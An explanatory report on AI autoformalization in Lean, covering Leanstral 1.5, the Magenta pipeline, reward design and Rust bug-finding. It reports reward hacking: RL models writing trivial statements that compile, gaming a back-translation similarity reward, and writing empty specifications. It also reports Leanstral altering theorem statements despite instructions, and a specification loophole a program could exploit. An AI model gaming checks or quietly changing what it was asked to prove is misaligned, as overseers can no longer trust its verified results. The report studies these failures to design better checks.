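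A good prover should revert a change in the proof if it is meant to prove the theorem. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have made the systems more likely to fix mistakes. But a system that fixes mistakes this way can't be used to find errors in a written proof.

Gui and colleagues also paraphrased each theorem and proof in four ways without changing the mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's share of fully correct outputs on miniF2F rose from 1.2% with the original wording to 12.7% with one paraphrase. ProofBridge beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 points on the original wording but lost to it on all four paraphrases. Comparing two systems on only one wording can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

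### What happens when compilation earns the reward

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models directly on translation, and their results depend heavily on the reward. *FormaRL* (2025) rewards a translation only if it passes Lean's syntax check and a language model finds it consistent with the English. When the researchers removed the consistency check, the model soon learned to write the same simple statement for every problem, one that always compiled but was unrelated to the problem. When they removed the syntax check instead, the model copied the English into its answer, which preserved the meaning but was not valid Lean.

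*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* also reports that rewarding compilation alone produces valid but empty statements. The researchers added a reward for similarity in meaning, or for passing BEq or BEq+ where a reference exists. With their best model, 26.0% of first attempts compiled, up from 17.3%, but BEq and BEq+ results improved only modestly. Compilation seems easier to teach than meaning, even when both are rewarded.

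Training can also reward trivial program specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications that a verifier checks against the code. A specification that requires nothing of the code always passes, so it can receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero reward to trivial conditions such as `ensures true`.

A reward for meaning can also be gamed. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) describes training a small model to translate statements so that, when another model translated its output back into English, the result was similar to the original. An embedding model measured the similarity, which served as the reward. Average similarity on unseen problems rose from 0.513 to 0.669. But when the "Lean" looked enough like English, the back-translating model sometimes repeated the original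 sentence word for word, which earned a perfect reward however bad the Lean translation was. Shebzukhov used the same similarity score to evaluate the model, so part of the improvement may come from this flaw.

*ReForm* (2025) trains a model to criticise its own drafts. The final statement earns a reward only if it compiles and a judge finds it consistent with the source. Each criticism earns a separate reward if it is accurate. Without that second reward, the model could learn to approve everything it writes.

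### What carries over to Leanstral 1.5

None of these experiments includes Leanstral 1.5, and nobody appears to have published one that does. How well their results apply to it depends on how closely it resembles the systems tested.

The result on compiler feedback is the most relevant because Leanstral also uses such feedback. Most of its translations will probably compile eventually, whether or not they are faithful. But the 22.1 points of unacceptable statements come from an agent built on GPT-5.2, and the figure can't be applied to another model. Astra and Opus 5.5 did much better in one attempt than that agent did with feedback, so the model's understanding of the mathematics seems to matter more than the feedback loop, though nobody has measured this for Leanstral.

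The provers' acceptance rates of 4.6% and 6.2% are a poor guide to how well Leanstral translates statements. Those models often ignored the request for a bare statement, while Mistral AI also trained Leanstral as a coding agent. Aristotle is a better comparison because Harmonic developed it to prove theorems, and the reviewers found 47 of its 59 translations faithful. A model that is good at proving can therefore also translate well, but skill at proving doesn't guarantee good translation, and Aristotle may have had training in translation that Leanstral lacked.

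Leanstral probably didn't learn to write empty statements the way FormaRL's model did. That model earned rewards for statements it wrote itself. Leanstral earned rewards for proving or disproving statements given in the task, so making the main statement easier would not have increased its reward.

Leanstral 1.5's work on auxiliary lemmas is more of a concern. If a lemma turns out to be false, a good prover changes it until it is true and still useful. When the lemma is a translation of somebody's claim, the same habit silently corrects the claim, and trying to disprove the corrected version would not expose the change.

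Leanstral could be tested directly with published materials. Zhang and colleagues have released their 227 statements and scripts, Cornish and colleagues have released their pairs of true and false steps, and Leanstral's weights are available. One could save Leanstral's first draft of each statement and the version that compiles, then have people who know Lean compare the two with the English to see how often its repairs change the meaning. The false steps would show whether Leanstral translates a mistake as written or removes it without saying so.

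## Experiments that pair Leanstral 1.5 with a separate formalizer

Researchers have used Leanstral 1.5 to prove statements that other models wrote. The most detailed experiment, *Magenta* (September 2026), starts from the English text of a competition problem and uses Leanstral only to write the proofs.

### How Magenta divides the work

| Role | Model | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | one of four, such as K2-Horizon-7B | the problem | a written solution and an answer |
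| Formalizer | Goedel-Formaliser-32B | the problem and the answer | a Lean statement |
| Statement judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the problem, answer and statement | "right" or "wrong" |
| Prover | Leanstral 1.5 | the problem, written solution and statement | a Lean proof |
| Error judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | all of the above and Lean's error message | "math error" or "code error" |

A statement has to compile before it goes to the statement judge. If Lean or the judge rejects it, the formalizer writes another, up to 512 times for the same answer. Leanstral then works on the accepted statement in Mistral Vibe, with access to Lean and up to 4 million output tokens per run. Its prompt includes instructions to copy the theorem's signature (everything before the proof) exactly and to follow the written solution without correcting it. Lean and SafeVerify check the result.

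If the check fails, the error judge classifies the failure as a code error or a math error. After a code error, Leanstral gets Lean's error message and tries again with the same statement. After a math error, the reasoner writes a new solution and answer, and the formalizer starts again from those.

One problem from AIME 2026, a US school competition, shows the whole cycle. The task is to count the functions π from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself that return every element to its starting point after six applications. The reasoner miscounted the applications as seven and answered 1, because only the identity function satisfies π⁷ = 1 on this set.

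The formalizer never sees the written solution, so it did not inherit the mistake. Its statement had the right exponent and the wrong answer:

```lean
theorem count_functions :
    Nat.card {π : Equiv.Perm (Fin 6) |
      ∀ a : Fin 6, (π ^ 6) a = a} = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The statement judge accepted this false theorem because its instructions require it to accept a theorem that faithfully combines the problem with the proposed answer. Leanstral now had a theorem containing π⁶ and a solution containing π⁷. It changed the 6 in the theorem to a 7 and proved that version, which is true. The pipeline accepts only proofs of the unchanged statement, so the attempt failed, and the error judge sent the problem back to the reasoner.

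The second solution used π⁶ and counted 396 permutations by the lengths of their cycles. The formalizer wrote a statement with 396, and Leanstral proved it with a tactic that makes Lean check all 720 permutations. The proof is valid, though the prompt allowed exhaustive computation only if the written solution used it.

If one model had solved the problem and written the statement in the same session, π⁷ could easily have ended up in the theorem. Lean would then have accepted a proof of the wrong answer. Misreadings like this caused 4 of the 14 math errors that the error judge found in K2-Horizon-7B's work on AIME 2026.

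### Results on competition problems

Magenta solved all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) with each of the four reasoners. Without Magenta, K2-Horizon-7B solved 69 and the best of the four, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 85. But these problems are no longer hard for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 solved 92 with a single answer to each, while Magenta allows up to 32 solutions per problem.

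K2-Horizon-7B with Magenta also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), after an average of 5.7 corrections. The researchers added a final judge for these problems because a written solution and its Lean proof sometimes supported different conclusions. A former IMO medallist and OpenAI's coding agent Codex marked the solutions.

Feedback was essential on the IMO problems. When the researchers replaced it with independent proof attempts, the pipeline solved 29 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems but only one of the six IMO problems. It failed on the remaining AIME problem because it started with a wrong answer, which more proof attempts could not correct.

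### The cost of statements and proofs

Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was a much better formalizer than Goedel on AIME 2026. Its first call succeeded on about 66% of the problems, compared with 42% for Goedel. Within six calls, Codex had succeeded on every problem and Goedel on about 68%. Goedel needed around 120 calls to succeed on all of them. The number of calls is an uneven measure, though, because Codex may do a lot of work in a single call. The percentages are also based on the statement judge's decisions, not a human expert's assessment of faithfulness.

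In a larger sample of Goedel's statements for the same 30 problems, about 67% compiled, and the judge accepted 33% of those, or 22% of the total. Goedel needed so many calls because it wrote between four and five statements for each one the judge accepted.

The researchers also compared Leanstral with Codex as the prover:

| Measure on AIME 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100% | 100% |
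| Solved without a failed outside check | 42% | 17% |
| Reasoner tokens needed to solve every problem | about 60,000 | about 900,000 |
| Tokens in verified proofs | about 11,000 | about 20,000 |
| Internal calls in the successful run | about 300 at the median, up to 3,000 | not visible |

Leanstral appears to need less computation than Codex by the measures visible from outside, because it compiles and repairs its work many times before returning it. When the researchers count those internal calls, Leanstral appears to need more, but the count leaves out Codex's hidden work. The data therefore don't show which prover needs more computation. The practical difference is that people can run Leanstral's calls on their own hardware instead of paying for each request.

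Leanstral was less careful about the rules. Forbidden constructs and other policy violations caused 27% of its failed outside checks and none of Codex's.

### Removing the statement judge

To measure what the statement judge contributes, the researchers ran the 30 AIME 2026 problems with and without it. Without the judge, the pipeline used the first statement that compiled. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

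| Outcome | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verified proof | 19 (63.3%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Verified proof, right answer | 19 (63.3%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| Verified proof, wrong answer | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of verified proofs | 0% | 45.5% |

All five wrong answers had valid Lean proofs. Three proved a weaker claim or a claim that already contained the answer. One statement left out an essential part of the problem, and another mistranslated the geometry. None relied on contradictory hypotheses.

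The pipeline proved 19 statements with the judge, which filters out bad translations, and 11 without it. Many bad translations are false, and Leanstral can't prove a false statement. When the judge rejects a translation, the formalizer can replace it before Leanstral starts work. Removing the judge also removed these extra attempts, so the drop in proofs reflects both changes.

The 63.3% is hard to reconcile with the headline result of 100% on the same problems. The only relevant difference the paper states is that the ablations ran "in batched mode" with a batch size of 32, to save computation. Batching could explain the lower figure if it limited the number of statements per problem, since Goedel often needs many attempts. However, the full pipeline solved 30 of 30 in another of these ablations, the experiment on independent proof attempts, so the difference remains unexplained. The comparison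 between 19 and 11 is still informative if both runs used the same limits, but 63.3% is a poor estimate of what Magenta can do.

The sample is also small, with no wrong answers in 19 proofs. Even if 15% of such proofs had wrong answers, a set of 19 would contain none about one time in twenty.

### How a right answer can hide a bad translation

If a problem has one correct answer and Lean accepts a proof of another, the statement must be unfaithful. A right answer doesn't show that the statement is faithful. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give an example about an increasing sequence of positive integers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive k, the terms numbered 2k − 1, 2k and 2k + 1 form a geometric progression, and those numbered 2k, 2k + 1 and 2k + 2 an arithmetic one. Given that a₁₃ = 2016, the task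 is to find a₁, which is 504. With other names, a formalizer's translation is:

```lean
theorem first_term (a : ℕ → ℤ)
    (increasing : StrictMono a) (positive : ∀ n, 0 < a n)
    (geometric : ∀ n, a (2 * n) ^ 2 = a (2 * n - 1) * a (2 * n + 1))
    (arithmetic : ∀ n, 2 * a (2 * n + 1) = a (2 * n) + a (2 * n + 2))
    (given : a 13 = 2016) :
    a 1 = 504 := by
  sorry
```

The error is that n can be 0, although k in the problem is positive. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 · 0 − 1 is 0, so the geometric condition becomes a(0)² = a(0) · a(1). Since a(0) is positive, it must equal a(1), which contradicts the hypothesis that the sequence increases. The theorem is therefore vacuous and could also be proved with 1 in place of 504.

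If the reasoner had proposed 504, Magenta's ablation would have counted this proof as correct. A statement of this kind is exposed only when the reasoner's answer is wrong, which would be about one case in five for a reasoner that is right 80% of the time, as K2-Horizon-7B is on AIME 2026. The five wrong answers in the ablation are therefore a minimum count of unfaithful statements. Some of the six right answers without the judge, and some of the 19 with it, may also have unfaithful statements.

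Lin and colleagues test whether a formal statement is faithful by checking if more than one answer can be proved. They replace the answer in the statement with a blank and give a prover several candidates. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a problem that has only one, they flag the statement as unfaithful. The test doesn't need a reference translation or a language model to judge the meaning.

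The researchers trained small provers for this task and compared them with Leanstral 1.5, which they did not train for it. The statements came from three open-weight formalizers, and the right answer was always among the eight candidates. Leanstral proved at least one answer for 34.0% of the statements and exposed 1.9% as unfaithful. The trained prover, with 1.7 billion parameters, proved at least one answer for 35.7% and exposed 2.7%. Its training gave an extra reward for proving two answers with the same proof. Leanstral again altered some statements despite instructions not to, and the researchers never sent those outputs to Lean.

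On statements from AIME 2026, Leanstral found a provable answer only 3.7% of the time, although Magenta solved every problem in that competition with the same prover. Lin and colleagues took five replies per statement and had no judge to replace bad statements. Magenta ran Leanstral for much longer with Lean's feedback and repeatedly requested new statements. Leanstral's success therefore depends heavily on the system around it.

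The two-answer test misses many errors, because an unfaithful statement may allow exactly one answer, or the prover may fail to find a second. But it catches errors that judges overlook. Across all their runs, Lin and colleagues flagged 225 statements. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both rated 17 of them faithful, and both reversed all 17 ratings after being told that Lean had accepted two answers. The test doesn't work for most theorems or program requirements, because they have no separate answer to vary.

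### Other pipelines with fixed statements

Another published pipeline, Kripner and Straka's *OpenProver* (2026), uses the first Leanstral, from March. A planner divides the proof among parallel workers, and separate verifiers criticise their output. Of 185 formal theorems from ProofNet, Leanstral proved 21.1% alone and 28.1% in the pipeline, with the same limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. The theorems were already in Lean, so the experiment did not test translation.

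*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use Leanstral, but it applies Magenta's division of roles to whole mathematical papers. A model first drafts all the definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A language model in a fresh session then compares the draft with the source paper, checking such things as quantifier order, variable types, and added or missing hypotheses. It can require a new draft but cannot write proofs. After it approves the draft, the prover is not allowed to change the statements.

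In one test, they skipped this review for a paper showing that a single triple of polynomials produces all Pythagorean triples. The draft compiled but described functions instead of polynomials. A version with functions misses the point of the theorem, because one can number all the triples and define a function that returns the nth one. The reviewed version used polynomials.

This is one example, and Milikić and colleagues have no experiment that isolates the effect of the review. On 145 statements from another project, the full system proved 81.2% of its own translations, while BEq+ accepted 75.7%. At least 5.5% of the statements therefore had a proof but failed BEq+. Some of those may be faithful, since BEq+ rejects many good translations. The researchers still have experts confirm that the final statements match the paper.

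### One model or several

A separate formalizer that hasn't read the solution can't copy the solution's mistakes into the formal statement. Giving the prover a fixed statement also stops it from substituting an easier one, which matters for Leanstral in particular because it altered statements in both experiments. In the π⁷ case, it did so partly because the prompt asked it to follow a solution that didn't fit the theorem.

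Neither protection requires different models. Magenta again solved every problem when GPT-5.6 Sol was both formalizer and prover, with DeepSeek still judging. Someone who has only Leanstral could write the statement in one session, review it in a second and prove it in a third. It is unclear how good the statements would be. A first test would be to replace Goedel with Leanstral in Magenta and compare its success rate on the first call with the earlier rates of 42% and 66%.

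Another drawback of a strict division is that Magenta has no direct way to use what a proof attempt reveals about a wrong translation. Suppose the reasoner's answer is right, but the formalizer leaves out a hypothesis, which makes the theorem false, and the statement judge misses the mistake. If the error judge classifies the failure as a code error, Leanstral has to keep trying to prove a false theorem, up to 4,096 times. If it classifies the failure as a math error, the reasoner has to redo a correct solution, and the formalizer gets another chance only as a side effect.

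A single model that both formalizes and proves could detect the missing hypothesis during the proof and add it, but it could just as easily add one that the source doesn't contain. A safer design would send the prover's disproof back to the formalizer, then have the judge check the revised statement.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) already use proofs to check statements in this way in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. One agent writes statements about programs, some meant to be true and others false, and a separate prover tries to prove or disprove each statement without changing it. If the prover disproves a statement that was meant to be true, either the program or the statement needs to be rechecked.

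## Leanstral 1.5 on real code: writing and proving specifications

Mistral has published one test in which Leanstral 1.5 writes the formal statements itself. The test, described in the July announcement, was an automated search for bugs in 57 repositories of code in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The model received no specifications. It read each program, inferred what the programmer had probably intended, stated this in Lean as properties the code should have, and tried to prove them. The search found real bugs, but it raised more than three false alarms for each real bug.

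### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean functions

Before Leanstral can prove anything about a Rust program, a tool called Aeneas has to turn the program into Lean functions. According to Lean's page about Aeneas, Son Ho, Jonathan Protzenko and Aymeric Fromherz developed it and presented it in 2022.

The main obstacle is memory. A Rust function can change a list in place, while a Lean function only takes and returns values. In many languages, understanding what a function does to a list also requires knowing which other parts of the program might be changing the same memory. Rust's compiler rules most of this out. While one part of a program holds a "mutable borrow", which is permission to change a value that belongs to another part, nothing else can read or change that value. Aeneas can therefore treat the borrow as an ordinary value that the function takes and returns. As *Scaling Verification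 of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains, the resulting Lean model does not represent pointers or memory.

Here is a Rust function that adds 1 to the entry at position i of a list:

```rust
fn bump(v: &mut Vec<u64>, i: usize) {
    v[i] += 1;
}
```

With shorter names than Aeneas uses, the Lean version looks roughly like this:

```lean
def bump (v : Vec U64) (i : Usize) : Result (Vec U64) := do
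  let (x, back) ← index_mut v i   -- fails if i is past the end of the list
  let y ← x + 1                   -- fails if x + 1 needs more than 64 bits
  ok (back y)
```

`index_mut` returns the entry x together with a function, `back`, that rebuilds the list with a new entry in x's place. `Result` means that `bump` either returns a list or fails. Ganguly and colleagues point out that proving a program never fails requires dealing with every such failure, including those that can't happen. Loops become separate Lean functions that pass the changing variables along.

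Aeneas can translate only part of Rust. *AUTOSPEC* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists unsafe code, generic types and most uses of traits (Rust's interfaces) among the features that its extended version of Aeneas can't translate. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to 2,356 programming problems, avoiding features such as hash tables and closures. Of these, 2,045 (87%) passed every stage, from Rust's own tests to a check that the Lean version gives the same outputs. The share is probably lower for ordinary repositories, whose programmers were not writing for Aeneas. Mistral does not say how much of the 57 repositories Aeneas could translate, so the testing could have covered anything from whole libraries to a few functions in each.

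### Four attempts to prove, four to disprove

For each property it writes, Leanstral gets four attempts at a proof. If all four fail, it gets four attempts to prove the negation. A property can therefore end up proved, disproved or undecided. Leanstral's training used the same task of proving a statement or its negation.

Leanstral disproved 47 properties. According to Mistral AI, 11 of these pointed to genuine bugs, and nobody had reported five of the 11 on GitHub before. News coverage tended to focus on the five new bugs. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, for example, mentions these but not the 47 disproofs.

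### An overflow in varinteger

Mistral describes one of the bugs, found in `datrs/varinteger`, a library that stores integers in as few bytes as possible. Lib.rs' *varinteger* lists the library at 94 lines, with a last release in July 2018 and about 2,000 downloads a month.

Small positive numbers take little space when stored this way, but small negative numbers don't, because a computer's usual representation of −1 looks like a very large positive number. "Zigzag" encoding avoids this by alternating between the signs, so that 0, −1, 1, −2 become 0, 1, 2, 3. A nonnegative n becomes 2n, and a negative n becomes −2n − 1. To decode an odd number v, one can compute −(v + 1)/2, which turns 3 back into −2.

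The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1. It is odd, and the formula correctly gives −2⁶⁴/2 = −2⁶³, the smallest signed 64-bit integer. But the program has to compute v + 1 first, and 2⁶⁴ doesn't fit in 64 bits. In a debug build, Rust stops the program with an error, while in a release build the sum wraps around to 0 and the program continues.

Mistral quotes the faulty expression, `(value + 1)`, and calls the result in release mode "silent corruption", but does not state which wrong value the function returns. Another integer-encoding library on Docs.rs halves and negates the sum. If this function does the same, it returns 0 instead of −9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

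A small Lean model of a decoder like this, with `none` for a crash, is:

```lean
def addOne (v : ℕ) : Option ℕ :=
  if v + 1 < 2 ^ 64 then some (v + 1) else none

def decode (v : ℕ) : Option ℤ :=
  if v % 2 = 0 then some ((v / 2 : ℕ) : ℤ)
  else (addOne v).map fun w => -((w / 2 : ℕ) : ℤ)
```

The property "decoding never crashes" is false, and one input is enough to disprove it:

```lean
theorem decode_can_crash :
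    ¬ ∀ v : ℕ, v < 2 ^ 64 → decode v ≠ none := by
  intro h
  exact h (2 ^ 64 - 1) (by norm_num) (by simp [decode, addOne])
```

Whether the search catches the bug depends on how the model words the property. Suppose Leanstral had written "if the decoder returns a number for an odd input, that number is negative":

```lean
∀ v r, v % 2 = 1 → decode v = some r → r < 0
```

This property is true and seems sensible to check, but it doesn't constrain the decoder's behavior at the one bad input, because the decoder returns nothing there. Leanstral could have proved the property, and the bug would have remained.

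Once the problem is known, it is easy to fix by computing −(v/2) − 1 for odd v, with v/2 rounded down. This gives the same answers, and every intermediate result fits. For v = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it gives −(2⁶³ − 1) − 1 = −2⁶³.

Mistral writes that testing and fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs) would typically miss an edge case like this. Purely random 64-bit inputs would almost never include it, but the largest and smallest values are among the first a careful tester tries. The documentation of a different library, Docs.rs' *Crate zigzag*, checks this pair of numbers in the other direction, and does the same for every integer size from 8 to 128 bits. Leanstral found a real bug without a hint, but the bug isn't a good example of one that only a formal proof could find.

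### What the 47 disproofs measure

Of the 47 disproved properties, 11 (about 23%) pointed to real bugs. The other 36 disproofs are presumably also valid, since Lean checks a disproof like any other proof. Those 36 properties fail for the translated program, but the program never needed to have them.

Mistral does not explain the 36, but several causes are likely. Leanstral may have required a property to hold for inputs that never occur. For example, a function that returns the largest element of a list fails on the empty list, but this does no harm if every caller checks for that first. The failure may also be deliberate. One of the programs in AutoSpec, a benchmark described below, factors a matrix and stops with the message "singular matrix" when it can't continue, so "this function never crashes" is false even though the program is correct. Leanstral may also have misstated a property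 it understood, as it did with the counter lemma on its model card, or Aeneas may treat some library function differently from Rust. Each cause needs a different remedy (better context, better judgement about failures, a check of the Lean statement, a check of the translation), so a list of the 36 with their causes would be more useful than the total.

For finding bugs, 23% is not bad. A reviewer who reads every report will read about four for each real bug and nine for each new one. A disproof often comes with a specific input, and running the original Rust program on that input quickly shows whether it misbehaves.

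The 23% is easy to misread as the share of Leanstral's properties that are faithful. It can't be that, because it leaves out everything the model proved or failed to decide. If Leanstral wrote 1,000 properties, the 36 bad ones we know about are 3.6% of them. If it wrote 60, they are 60%. Mistral does not give the total. The possible outcomes are:

| Result in Lean | The property matches the programmer's intention | The property doesn't match it |
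|---|---|---|
| Proved | the code is right in this respect | a bug may remain |
| Disproved | a bug (11) | a false alarm (36) |
| Undecided | unknown | unknown |

Only the middle row has numbers. The search can miss a bug if Leanstral writes no property about it or proves one that is too weak, like the one about negative results. We don't know how many bugs it missed in these ways. One way to find out would be to put known bugs into working programs and count how many the search reports. Ganguly and colleagues generate such programs by making small edits to ones that passed their tests, but they don't evaluate the edited programs.

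### Inferring the intention from the code

A specification is useful because it comes from somewhere other than the program. If a model derives the specification from the program, the specification may contain the same mistake it is supposed to help find.

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the programmer wrote `total > 100` instead of `total >= 100`. A model that reads this line will conclude that orders above 100 euros get the discount. It will state this as a property and Lean will accept the proof, but a customer who spends exactly 100 euros will still pay full price. A better prover wouldn't help, because the code is consistent and only the shop's terms and conditions show the mistake.

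Code contains some independent evidence of its purpose, such as names, comments, and other functions it must work with. Docs.rs' *Crate varinteger* lists both `signed_encode` and `signed_decode`, which suggests that decoding an encoded number should return the original number. The number −2⁶³ is a counterexample if the decoder crashes or returns 0. Other properties, including never crashing on valid input and many security properties, apply to most programs whatever their purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Mistral's method should work best on properties like these and worst on business rules like the discount.

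*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) presents an alternative, Rust-Prover, in which agents write the specification from a description of the intended behaviour. The system translates the code and the specification into Lean, where other agents and automated tactics prove that they agree. With a description of the discount, the error would show up as a disproof. The description can also be wrong or vague, but it is less likely to contain the same mistake as the code.

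Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar distinction from the point of view of a company that verifies software. They discuss an Anthropic developer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize a code library in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to tell whether the code is correct. Mistral's 57 repositories support the same conclusion. A disproof gives you something to investigate even if the property was a guess, but the value of proving a guessed property depends on how well it captures what the code should do.

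### What the AVL-tree proof covers

Mistral's other case study on code is a proof about AVL trees. An AVL tree stores sorted data in branches and rearranges itself after each change so that no branch gets much longer than the others. Inserting an element means walking down one branch to find its place, so it should take time proportional to the tree's height, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of elements.

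Leanstral 1.5 proved this for insertion and deletion in an existing implementation. The work took 2.7 million tokens and 22 rounds of compaction. The code uses a wrapper called `TimeM`, which stores a step count with each result. Leanstral had to track this count through every recursive branch and every way of rebalancing the tree. For insertion, it proved a bound of 48 steps per unit of height plus a constant, which Mistral AI calls almost tight. It then related the height to the number of elements.

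An AVL tree with a million elements has at most 28 levels, because the smallest one with 29 levels has 1,346,268 elements. Insertion into it therefore takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps, plus the constant.

Time in this theorem is measured in counted steps, not microseconds, and operations that don't add to the count are ignored. If comparing two elements counts as one step, then comparing two long texts counts the same as comparing two small numbers. The theorem also doesn't cover time spent waiting for memory, which often matters more in practice than the number of operations. These limits are normal for a result about time complexity, but someone who reads "verified insertion time" could expect more.

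A bound on time also doesn't imply that the tree ends up with the right contents. An "insertion" that discards the tree and returns an empty one takes hardly any steps and leaves a perfectly balanced tree, so it would meet the bound, just as the function returning an empty list met the first specification of sorting. Ruling it out requires a separate theorem, for example that the new tree contains the old elements and the inserted one. Mistral does not mention such a theorem, or say who wrote the statements that Leanstral proved. The case study is good evidence that Leanstral can sustain a long proof about a program, but it provides little evidence about whether Leanstral can choose what to prove.

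Even a proof that a program meets a complete specification doesn't cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib. The overflow, a write beyond the memory set aside for some data, was in the Lean runtime, which is the software that Lean programs run on.

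### AutoSpec: specifications written by people

AutoSpec, published in November 2026, tests models only on proving specifications, which is one half of Mistral's experiment. Li and Wang collected 159 Rust programs, translated them with an extended version of Aeneas and wrote a correctness theorem for each by hand. The programs average 171 lines and include sorting, number theory and graph algorithms. Lean's `comparator` tool rejected any proof that changed the theorem statement.

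| Agent | Tool calls allowed per program | Proved, out of 159 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 116 | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 30 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 20 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 17 | 10.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 100 | 16 | 10.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 10 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 6 | 3.8% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 400 | 4 | 2.5% |

Leanstral came last, although it had four times as many tool calls as the others. It succeeded on four programs, three from number theory and one from cryptography, all in the easier of the two groups.

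That is a surprisingly poor result for a model that solved 87% of PutnamBench. The limit of 400 calls may be part of the reason. On PutnamBench, Leanstral could use millions of tokens per attempt, and its longest successful runs in Magenta took far more than 400 internal calls. Leanstral also works in small steps. Li and Wang sorted each agent's tool calls into phases, and 54% of Leanstral's calls fell into the phase made up mostly of queries to the Lean server, compared with 3% for Opus 5.5. Leanstral therefore gets less done in 400 calls than one would expect from the four-to-one ratio.

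Unfamiliarity with Aeneas may be another reason. Its library has its own lemmas and tactics, which models rarely learn in training. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guide with useful lemmas, templates for proofs about loops and advice on the budget, its total rose from 17 programs to 51. Nobody has tried this with Leanstral. But the guide did not help with any of the 34 graph programs, and Leanstral failed on all of them too, so the structure of the programs is a separate difficulty.

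The low score is consistent with the bug search, because disproving a property takes only one bad input, while proving that a program with loops is correct usually requires an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop and is strong enough to imply the result. AutoSpec's theorems are probably also harder than most properties that Leanstral wrote for itself. But the low score suggests that the "undecided" row in the earlier table may cover many properties. If Leanstral can rarely prove a full specification of a program this size, then the lack of a disproof in Mistral's search is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

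AutoSpec's proofs also don't apply exactly to the programs as they run. Aeneas has no model of floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers normally use, so Li and Wang replaced them with exact rational or real numbers. They also replaced most fixed-width integers with integers of unlimited size, except where a program needs its numbers to wrap around. They acknowledge that the proofs are about idealised computations. This makes sense for studying algorithms, but v + 1 can't overflow when integers have unlimited size, so the proofs would miss the varinteger bug.

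### A gap in a specification written by hand

Specifications by experts can also be too weak, as in the example that Li and Wang print in full. The program factors a square matrix A. It returns a reordering of the rows and two triangular matrices, L and U, such that P · A = L · U, where P is the matrix that reorders the rows. The theorem states this equation, with P built from the returned list `perm`.

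But the theorem doesn't require `perm` to be a reordering. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and suppose a program returns the list 0, 0, which selects the first row twice. Then P · A has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2). If L has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and U has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), then L · U equals P · A, so the equation holds even though the program ignored the second row of A. The same trick works for square matrices of any size.

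In AutoSpec this is harmless, because the benchmark supplies a program that does return a real reordering. If a model had to write the program to fit the specification, it could pass with the trick. Adding a conclusion to the theorem that the entries of `perm` are all different and within range would rule out the trick. The theorem also assumes that the run succeeds, so a program that always fails would satisfy it too.

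Li and Wang had checked each example by testing the Rust code, comparing its outputs with those of the Lean version, and asking a reviewing agent to look for edge cases that might make a theorem impossible or trivial to prove. None of these checks is designed to find incorrect programs that would still satisfy the theorem.

### How well other models write specifications

Two older benchmarks, CLEVER and Verina, test models on writing a specification, a program and a proof. Li and Wang quote scores of 8.7% for Claude 3.7 on CLEVER's 161 tasks and 3.2% for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on Verina's 189. These are 2025-era models, and their scores are out of date as a measure of proving. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues resolved all 189 Verina tasks, by proof or disproof, with a system built on Anthropic's Fable 5. Rust-Prover has also proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 Rust problems in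 the VeriContest benchmark. Both systems were given the specifications, so these results don't measure how well a model would have written them.

Ganguly and colleagues also had an agent write specifications from the problem text and the Lean translation of a program. After duplicates and trivial claims were removed, 11,533 candidates remained for 2,045 programs. In a sample of 2,000, the prover found proofs for 1,054 (52.7%) within half an hour each. This percentage doesn't measure how well the agent wrote specifications, because the researchers asked for some false ones on purpose and the prover ran out of time on others. A proof shows only that the program satisfies the specification, which may still omit much of what the problem asked for.

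Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) test for this directly in *P³*. They wrote Lean specifications for the main functions of 108 open-source libraries and put each specification through three checks. The original code must satisfy the specification, versions altered with small changes in behaviour must violate it, and a language model checks that it isn't trivial or irrelevant.

The check with altered code would show that the property for the zigzag decoder is too weak. If we change the decoder so that every odd input comes out one too low, the results are still negative, so the property still holds. The check would probably also have found the gap in the matrix example if one of the altered programs had returned the same row twice.

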